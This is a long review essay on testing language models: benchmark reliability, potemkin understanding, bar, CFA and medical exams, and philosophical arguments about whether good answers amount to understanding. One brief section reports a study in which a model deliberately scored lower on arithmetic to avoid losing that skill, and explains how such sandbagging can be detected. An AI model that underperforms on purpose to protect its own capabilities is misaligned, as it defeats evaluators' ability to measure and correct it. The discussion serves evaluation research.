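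In *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025), models explained a topic, wrote questions from the explanation, and later answered those questions without seeing the explanation. They did worse on these questions than on an established benchmark covering the same subjects. This is weak evidence, because the models also wrote the answer keys, so an error in a key could make a right answer look wrong.

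*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) describes a more direct test. Models had to give a general formula for a school mathematics problem, then apply it to a matching problem with a new setting and new numbers. For example, if someone has *a* eggs, eats *b*, bakes with *c* and sells the rest at *d* dollars each, the income is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems and applied it correctly in 181 of those 191 cases, but in only 90 when the new numbers were much larger.

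Such a failure rate could easily cause a false pass. Suppose an agent averages 0.7 on literature and supplies a correct multiplication program. If the two subjects count equally, the examiner credits it with 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, above a passing grade of 0.8. But if it gets only 90 in 191 multiplications right and each mistake scores 0.1, it averages about 0.52 on multiplication, and its true expected score is 0.61.

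Barman and colleagues also supplied a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every intermediate step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its steps followed the rule in only 24 of them. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 sums right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that models make mistakes when they carry out many steps, even if they have a perfect plan and all the knowledge they need, and that researchers have wrongly blamed some of these failures on poor reasoning.

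The wording of a question can also determine whether a model applies a rule. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a small function that returns random whole numbers. The function's arithmetic stayed the same, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were called "max" and "min", and in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

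Those models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, but the best models still show a gap. In *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents used a computer or a simulated robot to do tasks with unusual rules, such as boxing only certain cards. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about the computer rules and 98% of those about the robot rules, but completed only 58% and 20% of the matching tasks. A failure doesn't always mean that the agent misapplied the rule, since many tasks also involve long workflows or fine movements of a robot arm.

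*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests models on experiments in simulated laboratories, gives a better picture of how often models follow their stated plans. Decisions that a model had described in full beforehand earned 87% of the available score. Eleven of these decisions lost marks, but in nine of those cases the model had followed its plan and then misread or badly reported its results. Decisions missing from the plan earned 62%, so a model can often do things it hasn't explained.

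### Spot checks and what they cost

An examiner who doubts the second assumption can ask the agent some of the covered questions anyway. If the agent answers 300 random multiplication questions without a mistake, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its error rate for such questions. Whether that is good enough depends on which part of the test worries the examiner.

Take an agent that averages 0.82 over the mixed scope, with perfect multiplication and 0.64 on literature. It needs 2,335 questions to reach a passing grade of 0.8 without an explanation, and 888 if the examiner trusts its program completely. If the examiner checks both halves and splits the error allowance equally between them, the totals are:

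| Multiplication checks | Literature questions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,249 | 2,549 |
| 600 | 1,519 | 2,119 |
| 1,000 | 1,323 | 2,323 |

Too few checks leave doubt about multiplication that extra literature questions have to offset. About 600 checks is close to the best choice, and it saves only 9% of the questions. For agents further above the passing grade, separate checks of this kind add more questions than they save.

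Spot checks don't reduce the number of questions needed to test for ridiculous answers. Multiplication makes up half the scope, so a rate of 0.001 there would be enough to reach the overall limit of 0.0005. To rule out such a rate in either half without trusting the program, the examiner needs 2,995 flawless answers from each. That is 5,990 in total, the same number as without an explanation.

The examiner can still save on marking by running the agent's program to get the right answers to the multiplication questions. People then have to mark only the 2,995 literature answers. At $10 each, that costs about $30,000 instead of $60,000. Any calculator could do the same for multiplication, so the agent's program adds nothing there. Such a program could help in subjects where no one has written one yet, provided someone first checks that it is correct.

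Random checks can also miss isolated failures. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* reports that GPT-5.2, without tools, correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126 but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. One such error hardly affects an expected score, but it breaks the assumption that the agent applies its procedure to every covered question.

### Running the code instead

The other remedy is to let a computer carry out the procedure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm but loses track of the variables while carrying it out. Running the model's code in an external interpreter avoids the problem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar division of work for simulating an agent's surroundings, in which the model writes the code and the computer runs it the same way every time.

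Whether this tests the agent or the code depends on what the examiner counts as the agent. If a school's tutor always sends multiplications to its program, pupils are using the model and the interpreter together, so running the program is a fair test of the tutor's multiplication. But the program's perfect score doesn't predict the answers pupils will get if the tutor usually multiplies without it.

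A tutor with an interpreter can still go wrong before or after the program runs. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* points out that a model may not call a calculator for small numbers, or may make a mistake when it uses the result. The program takes two numbers, but a pupil may ask how many bottles there are in 47 crates of 312. The model has to recognise this as a multiplication, pass on the right numbers and report the product. The examiner therefore has to run the checks on the whole system, in the words a pupil might use, and the verdict applies only to the model with its interpreter.

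## Whether an exam result means the same for a model as for a person

A teacher who takes a good mark as a sign of wider ability is relying on experience with students. That experience may be a poor guide to a language model with the same mark. How much this matters depends on whether models make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work because people misunderstand things in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

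The formal version starts with X, the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that meets this condition:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

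Suppose people have only four ideas of what a haiku is: the correct one, any three-line poem, any 5-8-5 poem, or any poem of 17 syllables. Two questions are then enough to test a person. Asking about a 5-8-5 poem catches the first two mistakes, and asking about a single line of 17 syllables catches the third, so anyone who rejects both has the right idea. But there are 1,024 ways to label ten poems as haikus or not, and answers about two of them leave 256 possibilities. For example, a model might reject both poems because it thinks nothing is a haiku, a mistake people don't make.

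Keystone sets are therefore valid for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can hold, is the same as F_h, though it would be enough for F_l to contain nothing outside F_h. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages, for a model that answers a whole keystone set correctly but still has the concept wrong. The condition only limits which mistakes models can make, so a model could recognise haikus in a way no person does and still hold f*.

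### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by using definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, generating an example under given constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The table gives the average results for concepts that the models had defined correctly:

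| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

A model that guesses gets half of the yes/no questions wrong, so the paper doubles the classification rate to make chance level equal 1. This amounts to the correction for guessing described earlier, so a doubled rate of 0.55 means that a model knows 45% of the answers.

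The paper reports the other two rates without doubling them. If they were doubled, only 20% of those answers would have been wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, has a rate of 1.00 for generating game theory examples, with a standard error of zero, so it failed every time. A doubled rate of 1.00 would mean that it failed half the time, and the standard error would be well above zero.

A definition alone may be too weak a keystone. A teacher might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until they have applied it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding the concept if it then classified ten more examples correctly. The extra keystone questions improved the results only modestly. This standard is strict, though, since an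 agent that classifies each example correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

### Would people have done better?

The experiment has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understand the concepts would not make such mistakes, but support this only with examples chosen to illustrate it. Their claim is convincing for rhymes and much less so for game theory. The seven models failed about 71% of the generation tasks in game theory on average, compared with 40% for literary techniques and 16% for psychological biases. One game theory task asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can do better without another doing worse). A student who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong at the first attempt.

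Another problem arises in the classification of psychological biases, where the models read Reddit posts and judged whether the writer showed, for example, "naive cynicism", the belief that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so a psychologist who disagreed with the other two would also have been marked wrong.

People memorise definitions too. The formal argument rules out passing by memorisation alone, because it requires that only someone who understands the concept can answer the whole keystone set, but the study didn't check whether definitions meet that requirement for people. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* points out that academic exams don't always reflect students' abilities and favour those who are good at exams.

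Stating a definition correctly is probably even weaker evidence of understanding for a model, which has read far more definitions than any student. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about what to call the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model can answer it by recalling a phrase from its training data, and even a person can't work out the name without having met it before.

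*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against a double standard in which researchers excuse people's slips as irrelevant to what they know but count models' slips against them. If people who had defined the concepts correctly failed 25% of the generation tasks, the models' 40% failure rate would look much less alarming. The experiment shows that a correct definition from these models was a poor guide to whether they could use the concept, but not how much better a guide it is for people.

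### When a model marks its own answers

A second test needed no human markers. When a model answered a question from the MMLU benchmark correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues had it write five related questions, answer them, and then mark its answers in separate prompts. It also marked versions of the answers to which it had added a subtle error. The reported failure rate of 0.62 is again doubled, so about 31% of the marks differed from the expected ones.

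According to the paper, having a model mark its own answers gives a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses a mistake when the model accepts its own wrong answer. If the model rejects its answer, either the answer or the mark is wrong, and either error would reveal a misunderstanding. In the paper's example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

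The argument assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, but the model may have written an ambiguous question or made an arithmetic mistake. The instructions also told it to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so it could have rejected a good answer over a minor detail.

A simpler test also casts doubt on the figure. The models generated examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts and then classified them. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never contradicted itself, with a doubled rate of 0.03, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o. In the MMLU test, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, at 0.66 against 0.46. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, one would expect their results to agree more closely.

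### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated these experiments with the leading models of late 2026. The closest result for such a model is from ICLWorld, where GPT-6 Astra answered nearly all the questions about the rules correctly but completed far fewer of the tasks that required following them.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models with public weights on 1,600 puzzles about coloured grids. In each puzzle, the model sees three examples of a rule, such as recolouring every object inside a rectangle, and has to apply it to ten new grids. The best model solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model solved all ten in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

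The 24% is low, but far higher than random slips would produce. If a model had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The best models therefore seem to have applied some rules reliably and others only sometimes or not at all. An examiner who used one grid per puzzle as a keystone would have credited them with many rules they couldn't apply consistently.

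### Do models make the same mistakes as students?

The argument about keystones depends on whether F_l resembles F_h, which researchers can study more directly by comparing models' mistakes with people's. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 four-option questions that students had answered. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 33% expected from choosing a wrong option at random. The probabilities that the models assigned to the wrong options correlated only moderately with the students' choices, at 0.28 to 0.37.

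Models and students therefore share some mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions. But teachers write the wrong options to catch students' misconceptions, so these questions can't reveal mistakes that no student would make.

Models can also be right for reasons that wouldn't help a person. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (Ananya) describes a 2021 study that used puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The researchers altered the sentences until they made no sense, and RoBERTa, an early language model, still chose the right answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It must have got some answers from word associations. For example, a roof is more often "repaired" than a tree.

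Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in two groups. Personality questionnaires don't measure the same thing in models as in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and in which their answers didn't show the five personality traits found in people. Knowledge exams may do better because their questions have right answers. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, but how closely the difficulty rankings match varies widely between subjects and tests.

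### A random sample doesn't need human-like mistakes

None of this undermines the test that Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose, because a random sample of the questions in scope shows how well an agent answers them overall, however strange its mistakes are. Mancoridis and colleagues make the same point about AP exams, which American students take for university credit. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of AP questions should get about 95% on another such sample.

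Using an exam result as evidence of abilities outside the exam's scope requires assuming that the test-taker makes human-like mistakes. A teacher may expect a student who did well on a written chemistry exam to notice when a laboratory result makes no sense, but the exam itself supports that expectation no better for a student than for a model.

An examiner who cares about classification, generation and editing can put them in the scope. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a mistake 0.1. The seven models in the potemkin experiment would average about 0.95 if the scope included only definitions, and about 0.75 if it gave equal weight to definitions and these three abilities. With a passing grade of 0.8, they would pass on the narrow scope and fail on the wider one. The examiner would not have to assume anything about how models misunderstand concepts.

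### Lawyers' and financial analysts' exams

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. In 2024 Eric Martínez re-analysed this result and found that it compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. Compared with people who passed, it scored at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

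GPT-4's answers were the same in every comparison, so its percentile changed only because the comparison group did. All norm-referenced scores have this weakness. The original figure is still used despite this, and *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) puts the bar exam result near the 90th percentile.

Finance exams use fixed pass marks. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave models 980 questions from mock exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. All six reasoning models that they tested passed all three levels:

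| Level | Pass mark | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| I | 70% overall and 60% in each topic | 97.6% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| II | 60% overall and 50% in each topic | 94.3% (GPT-5) |
| III | 63% on average over multiple-choice and written answers | about 86% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |

The older ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, failed every level. Another 2025 paper, *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, set the pass mark for Level III at 65%. It also found that many leading models passed, though their essay scores varied considerably.

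Patel and colleagues conclude that the models surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level analysts, but the exam results aren't enough to support this. An employer can reasonably expect a person who passes to handle much of the work the exam leaves out, such as finding reliable data or noticing that a client has misunderstood the risks. A mock exam doesn't show whether a model can do these things. The models' results were also uneven within the exam. The best ones made almost no mistakes in quantitative methods but got about 17% to 21% of the ethics questions at Level II wrong.

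### Medical exams and medical practice

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of the Spanish exam for specialist training, notes that models now pass medical licensing exams, often by a wide margin. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists skills that written exams leave out, including taking a patient's history, doing a physical examination and making decisions with incomplete information. It warns against concluding from high scores that models outperform doctors.

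*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on recalling medical guidelines and on applying them. On 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, the systems scored 97.5% to 99.7%. On 852 short cases that stated the clinical question, they earned 29% to 66% of the available points. On 365 real laboratory reports, where they also had to work out what the problem was, they earned 18% to 45%.

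The drop is large, but it reflects differences between the tests as well as the difference between knowledge and practice. The guideline questions were multiple-choice, while the cases required written answers that earned points for many separate details. Some points required naming a supporting source, which a good doctor might not think to do, and no doctors took the test for comparison. Two of the models scored higher when Zhao and colleagues asked them for more detailed answers.

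The results show that guideline recall can't be used to choose between these systems. The best and worst systems differed by at most seven correct answers on the guideline questions, yet scores on the cases differed widely. Even performance on the short cases was an uncertain guide to performance on the laboratory reports. Qwen3.8-Max came third on the short cases and ninth on the reports, while OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine, came seventh on the short cases and first on the reports. Across all ten systems, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to 0.73. Only trials in real clinics can show whether any of these scores predicts how patients fare.

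### Failing a test despite having the ability

A bad result can be as misleading as a good one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite it because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but seldom ask whether it failed for some reason other than a lack of competence.

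A model may fail a test because the task requires something besides the ability being tested. To test whether a model has learned grammar, researchers can ask it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results because the model doesn't have to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

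Unequal test conditions can also distort a comparison between people and models. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Many models also fail problems when they have to answer at once but solve them when they can write out intermediate steps. Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. For example, small networks trained on a type of addition have learned a general method but still made mistakes on new problems because of answers they had memorised.

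It isn't always clear which of a question's demands are irrelevant to the subject being tested. Models do worse at letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Some researchers attribute this to a failure of analogical reasoning, others to the counting that the shuffled version requires. The examiner has to decide whether counting is within the exam's scope.

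Under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, a failure counts whatever its cause, because the definition depends only on the answers. This is fair if the test conditions match the way people will use the agent. A tutor that must answer pupils immediately should take the test without extra time to reason. To find out what the model can do at its best, it makes sense to try other wordings and allow more reasoning. But keeping the best score from 20 formats raises the risk of a false pass, just as testing 20 versions of a model does, so the examiner should apply the same correction or retest the best format on new questions.

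### Failing on purpose

A model can also give wrong answers deliberately, which the error allowance doesn't cover. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, let models read that a high score in arithmetic would lead to the removal of that skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored much lower than it could have. This matters most in tests for dangerous knowledge, where wrongly failing a model is a more serious error than wrongly passing it.

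A very low score can suggest that a model recognises the right answers and avoids them. An agent that knows nothing and guesses on 100 four-option questions gets about 25 right, and its chance of getting five or fewer is less than one in a million. An agent hiding its knowledge more carefully would aim for 25, and its score could not be told apart from guessing. In that case, the developer could train a copy of the model on a few similar questions. If the copy's score on new questions rises sharply after very little training, the model probably had most of the knowledge already.

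## Whether answering questions well is understanding

Leyton-Brown and Shoham conclude that an agent understands a scope if it passes a fair test, with a random sample, no leaked questions and accurate marking. They argue that understanding a scope is answering questions well over the whole of it, so good answers aren't evidence of anything further. On a weaker reading, good answers are only evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

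They base this on pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that ties the meaning of a concept to its practical consequences. Charles Peirce wrote in 1878 that when we consider what practical effects an object might conceivably have, "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object". Someone who says that an agent answers everything well but doesn't really understand therefore has to name a practical difference that real understanding would make.

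But the maxim alone doesn't justify the test. The effects Peirce has in mind include everything an agent might conceivably do, whereas the test covers only its answers to the questions in one scope. Two agents that give the same answers to every question in a chemistry scope may still respond differently when a pupil asks something outside it. So a pragmatist can accept the maxim and still think the scope leaves out part of understanding.

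### A table and an equation

Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for a limited set of fall times. EQUATION ignores air resistance and calculates the distance as ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the fall time. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

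If mistakes score 0.1, LOOK-UP averages 0.85 and EQUATION averages 0.78, so only LOOK-UP passes at a passing grade of 0.8. Someone who thinks performance is understanding has to accept that verdict, but someone who treats performance as evidence of understanding can reject it by pointing to the formula inside EQUATION.

A defender of the stronger claim can reply that the scope was badly chosen because it left out times missing from the table, which may list 1 second and 2 seconds but not 1.5. Suppose the examiner gives half the weight to those missing times, LOOK-UP scores 0.3 on them for answering "I don't know", and EQUATION does as well as before. LOOK-UP's average falls to 0.57, so only EQUATION passes at a passing grade of 0.7. This is a good reply, but the examiner needs a reason to include those times. The obvious reason is an idea, formed independently of the test, of what it takes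 to understand falling objects.

Chen and colleagues note that AI researchers usually draw conclusions about a more general ability than the benchmark covers, so in practice most of them treat performance as evidence of that ability.

### Turing and the oral examination

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a popular reading that defines intelligence as passing the test, much as Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test defines understanding.

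Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reads Turing differently, as describing how people would come to judge machines rather than defining thought. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and asked instead whether a machine could do well in the game. He also expected that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

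Passing for human is an odd requirement for understanding chemistry, since an agent could fail by being too accurate. Turing's remark about oral examinations is a closer precedent for the 2024 test. He wrote that people already use the game, without the human competitor, to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a poet whose sonnet compares someone to a summer's day whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet replies that it wouldn't scan.

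An oral examiner can choose each question in response to the last answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's examiner can't, because it draws questions independently, although a short exchange with follow-ups fixed in advance could count as one question. However, the scoring function makes the judgement less personal. Rapaport compares Turing's judges to those in a television cooking competition, where someone who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that the others love. A scoring function also reflects somebody's judgement, but the examiner can write it down before seeing any answers.

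### Can an agent game the test?

A 2021 paper by Potts and co-authors distinguishes three ways to decide whether a system understands: inspecting its internals, checking how things inside it correspond to things in the world, and testing its behaviour. Potts and co-authors prefer the first two because tests are fallible and developers can manipulate them or fit a system too closely to them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reply that those two methods capture valid intuitions but are too ill-defined to apply rigorously. They agree that the tests Potts and co-authors criticised were the wrong ones.

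Some tests are easy to fool. In the 1960s a simple program called ELIZA convinced some people that they were talking to a psychiatrist. *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (Levesque, 2009) adds the example of a program that only writes "I love the Yankees!", which might be indistinguishable from a fanatical baseball fan. Such tricks depend on keeping the conversation narrow, so random questions from a large scope defeat them.

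On the stronger claim, seeing the sampled questions in advance is cheating. But it isn't cheating for developers to train an agent on every type of question in the scope, even purely to pass the test, because the agent would still meet the definition as long as it answered the unasked questions equally well. A critic who objects to that agent must think understanding requires something besides good answers.

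### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a large book of instructions. People pass him messages in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up which characters to write in reply, and the people outside can't tell his replies from a native speaker's. Searle still doesn't know any Chinese, so he concludes that the right behaviour doesn't establish understanding.

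The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that Searle only carries out the instructions, while the system made up of him and the book understands Chinese. Searle responded that if he memorised the book, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Levesque objects that this depends on the book. If it taught translation between Chinese and English, with plenty of grammar and examples, anyone who memorised it would learn Chinese as a second language. Searle needs a book that lets someone produce perfect Chinese without learning any, and Levesque argues that no such book exists. Since nobody knows what a complete book for Chinese would contain, he considers a simpler room, in which a person who can't add has to give the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers.

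A pamphlet-sized book is enough for this. It starts with a table of the sums of single digits, then gives procedures for using the table to add a digit to a three-digit number, add up a column of twenty digits, and work through the columns from right to left, carrying as needed. Levesque concludes that a person who memorises this book has learnt to add.

But he also concedes that this person may never have heard of addition and need not know that the symbols stand for numbers. Searle could accept the whole example and say it supports his view, since the person gets the sums right without understanding what they are about.

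Leyton-Brown and Shoham could answer by widening the scope to include questions such as how many apples are in a basket after someone adds 12 to the 30 already there. The pamphlet would then no longer be enough. If a longer book let the person answer all such questions, in any natural wording, Searle would presumably say that the person still didn't know the meaning. The two sides would then be using different definitions of understanding, and asking more questions could not settle their disagreement.

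### A table of every answer

Block objects that a machine could pass the Turing test using only a lookup table. Its designers would fix the maximum length of a conversation, work out a sensible reply to everything a judge could say within that length, and store the replies in the table. The machine would only look up each reply, and its designers would have done all the thinking. Similarly, a table of good answers to every question in a scope would meet any passing grade and any ridiculousness limit.

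Levesque's reply is that such a table could not physically exist. In his adding room, each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the number of possible lists is

(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰

A table would need an entry for each of the 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of numbers. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ sums. With the more usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms, each would have to store 10¹²⁰. Because the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, a smaller table could list each combination once, but it would still need over 10¹⁸¹ entries. A table with 10²⁰ entries, about the most that Levesque thought anyone could build, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a random list.

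Shieber (2014) makes a similar calculation for conversation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*. He assumes 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, or about 17 bits a second. Each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations, and so the size of the table, by about 100,000. Even a machine as big as the universe, storing one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, would run out of space after 37 seconds of conversation. At the speed of light, a reply from the far side of this machine would take billions of years to arrive, and allowing for this delay lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius, with a more reasonable terabit per cubic centimetre, could manage 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

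### What the counting reply doesn't rule out

Some scopes are small enough to cover with a table of answers. At 8 bytes per answer, a table for the 4 trillion questions in the earlier arithmetic scope takes up 32 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. By the definition, a machine that looks up its answers in this table understands that scope perfectly. Levesque would disagree, because looking up answers doesn't show how to add longer numbers or longer lists. An examiner who agrees with him has to ask for such sums.

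Even when the scope is vast, a table of stored answers can pass if a small fraction of the questions carries most of the weight. Suppose an examiner weights questions by how often customers ask them, and the million most common ones carry 75% of the weight. Suppose also that "I don't know" always scores 0.3. A table that gives perfect answers to the million questions and "I don't know" to everything else averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.825. It never gives a ridiculous answer, so it passes if the passing grade is 0.8.

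The counting reply also supports the weaker claim, that passing is evidence of intelligence, more than the stronger claim, that passing is *logically* sufficient for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* presents Block's machine as an objection to the stronger claim. The machine only has to be conceivable for this objection to work, because a definition should hold in imaginary cases too. Shieber accepts that intelligence doesn't follow logically from passing, but argues that the test can still reveal whether the further conditions for it hold. His calculation supports treating a pass as evidence, because no real agent that passes a long enough test can be using a table.

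Leyton-Brown and Shoham could consistently accept that Block's look-up table understands, but they would then have no explanation for why so many people think it lacks something. Chen and colleagues expect any account of understanding to help explain what, if anything, a look-up table lacks.

Finally, an agent can be far more compact than a table and still use shortcuts. Levesque argues that anyone who adds twenty ten-digit numbers without a giant table has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that this is addition even if the method is bizarre. That is plausible when only the exact sum counts as correct, because every digit matters. But if an examiner gives full marks for any answer within 1%, a program can get them by adding only the first three digits of each number and treating the other seven as zeros, which makes its answers about 0.1% too low on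 average.

Chemistry questions often have several acceptable answers, and a passing grade of 0.8 allows some mistakes, so a shortcut can score well in chemistry too. The counting reply can't rule out such a shortcut. New questions on which the shortcut fails can expose it, just as asking for the exact sum would expose the three-digit program.

### What else understanding might require

Many philosophers think understanding takes more than giving correct answers. They say someone who understands a subject grasps how things in it are connected, can explain them and can handle unfamiliar cases. Alison Hills and Stephen Grimm both emphasise new and hypothetical cases, and Hills also emphasises principled explanation. Chen and colleagues report that James Woodward equates grasping connections with being able to answer "What if things had been different?" questions.

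An examiner can add such questions to the scope. For example, 4 grams of hydrogen and 32 grams of oxygen make 36 grams of water. With only 2 grams of hydrogen, they would make 18 grams and leave half the oxygen unused. With the original 4 grams of hydrogen but twice as much oxygen, they would still make 36 grams. An agent that has memorised only the original result can't work out either answer from it. Questions can also ask what follows from a claim or why it is true, although explanations are harder to score.

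Other signs of understanding don't show up in any single answer. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that someone who understands makes mistakes in a pattern that reflects the limits of their assumptions, whereas someone who doesn't understand fails erratically. Averaging the scores of separate answers hides this difference. An examiner could treat a family of related problems as one question and score the answers together, but would have to decide how much credit to give a consistent mistake.

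Some understanding, such as a craftsman's feel for materials, is hard to put into words. A test can cover it only if answers can include actions, such as carrying out an experiment, and the examiner can score them.

No question can test an agent's history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learnt about a patient, Alex, from their conversations. Conversations with another person, Alex B., would have left the therapist in the same state, but they never took place. One may want to say that the therapist understands Alex and not Alex B., yet it would answer every question about either of them in the same way. The link to the world that Potts and co-authors care about might matter here, although it wouldn't change the therapist's advice.

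Questions can't test for conscious experience either, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires it. Chen and colleagues give the example that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. Someone who sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn may understand this more deeply than someone who knows only the number. An agent can state the number and describe the comparison, but its answers don't show whether it experiences anything.

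### Looking inside the model

Leyton-Brown and Shoham hold that an agent's internals add nothing useful to what its answers show. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that recent research on models' internals makes it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate patterns in text. Beckmann and Queloz look for three levels of understanding: concepts, facts that connect the concepts, and principles that unify many facts.

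During training, some models change from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION. For a long time they seem only to memorise their training examples, then they abruptly start to get new examples right. By several measures, their internal complexity usually falls at the same time. A test that used only training examples could miss the change, because the model was already getting those right.

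Showing that a model has a concept requires more than finding a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a word. Researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet found a pattern that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and is strongest only when the bridge is present. When they raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the pattern influences what the model writes.

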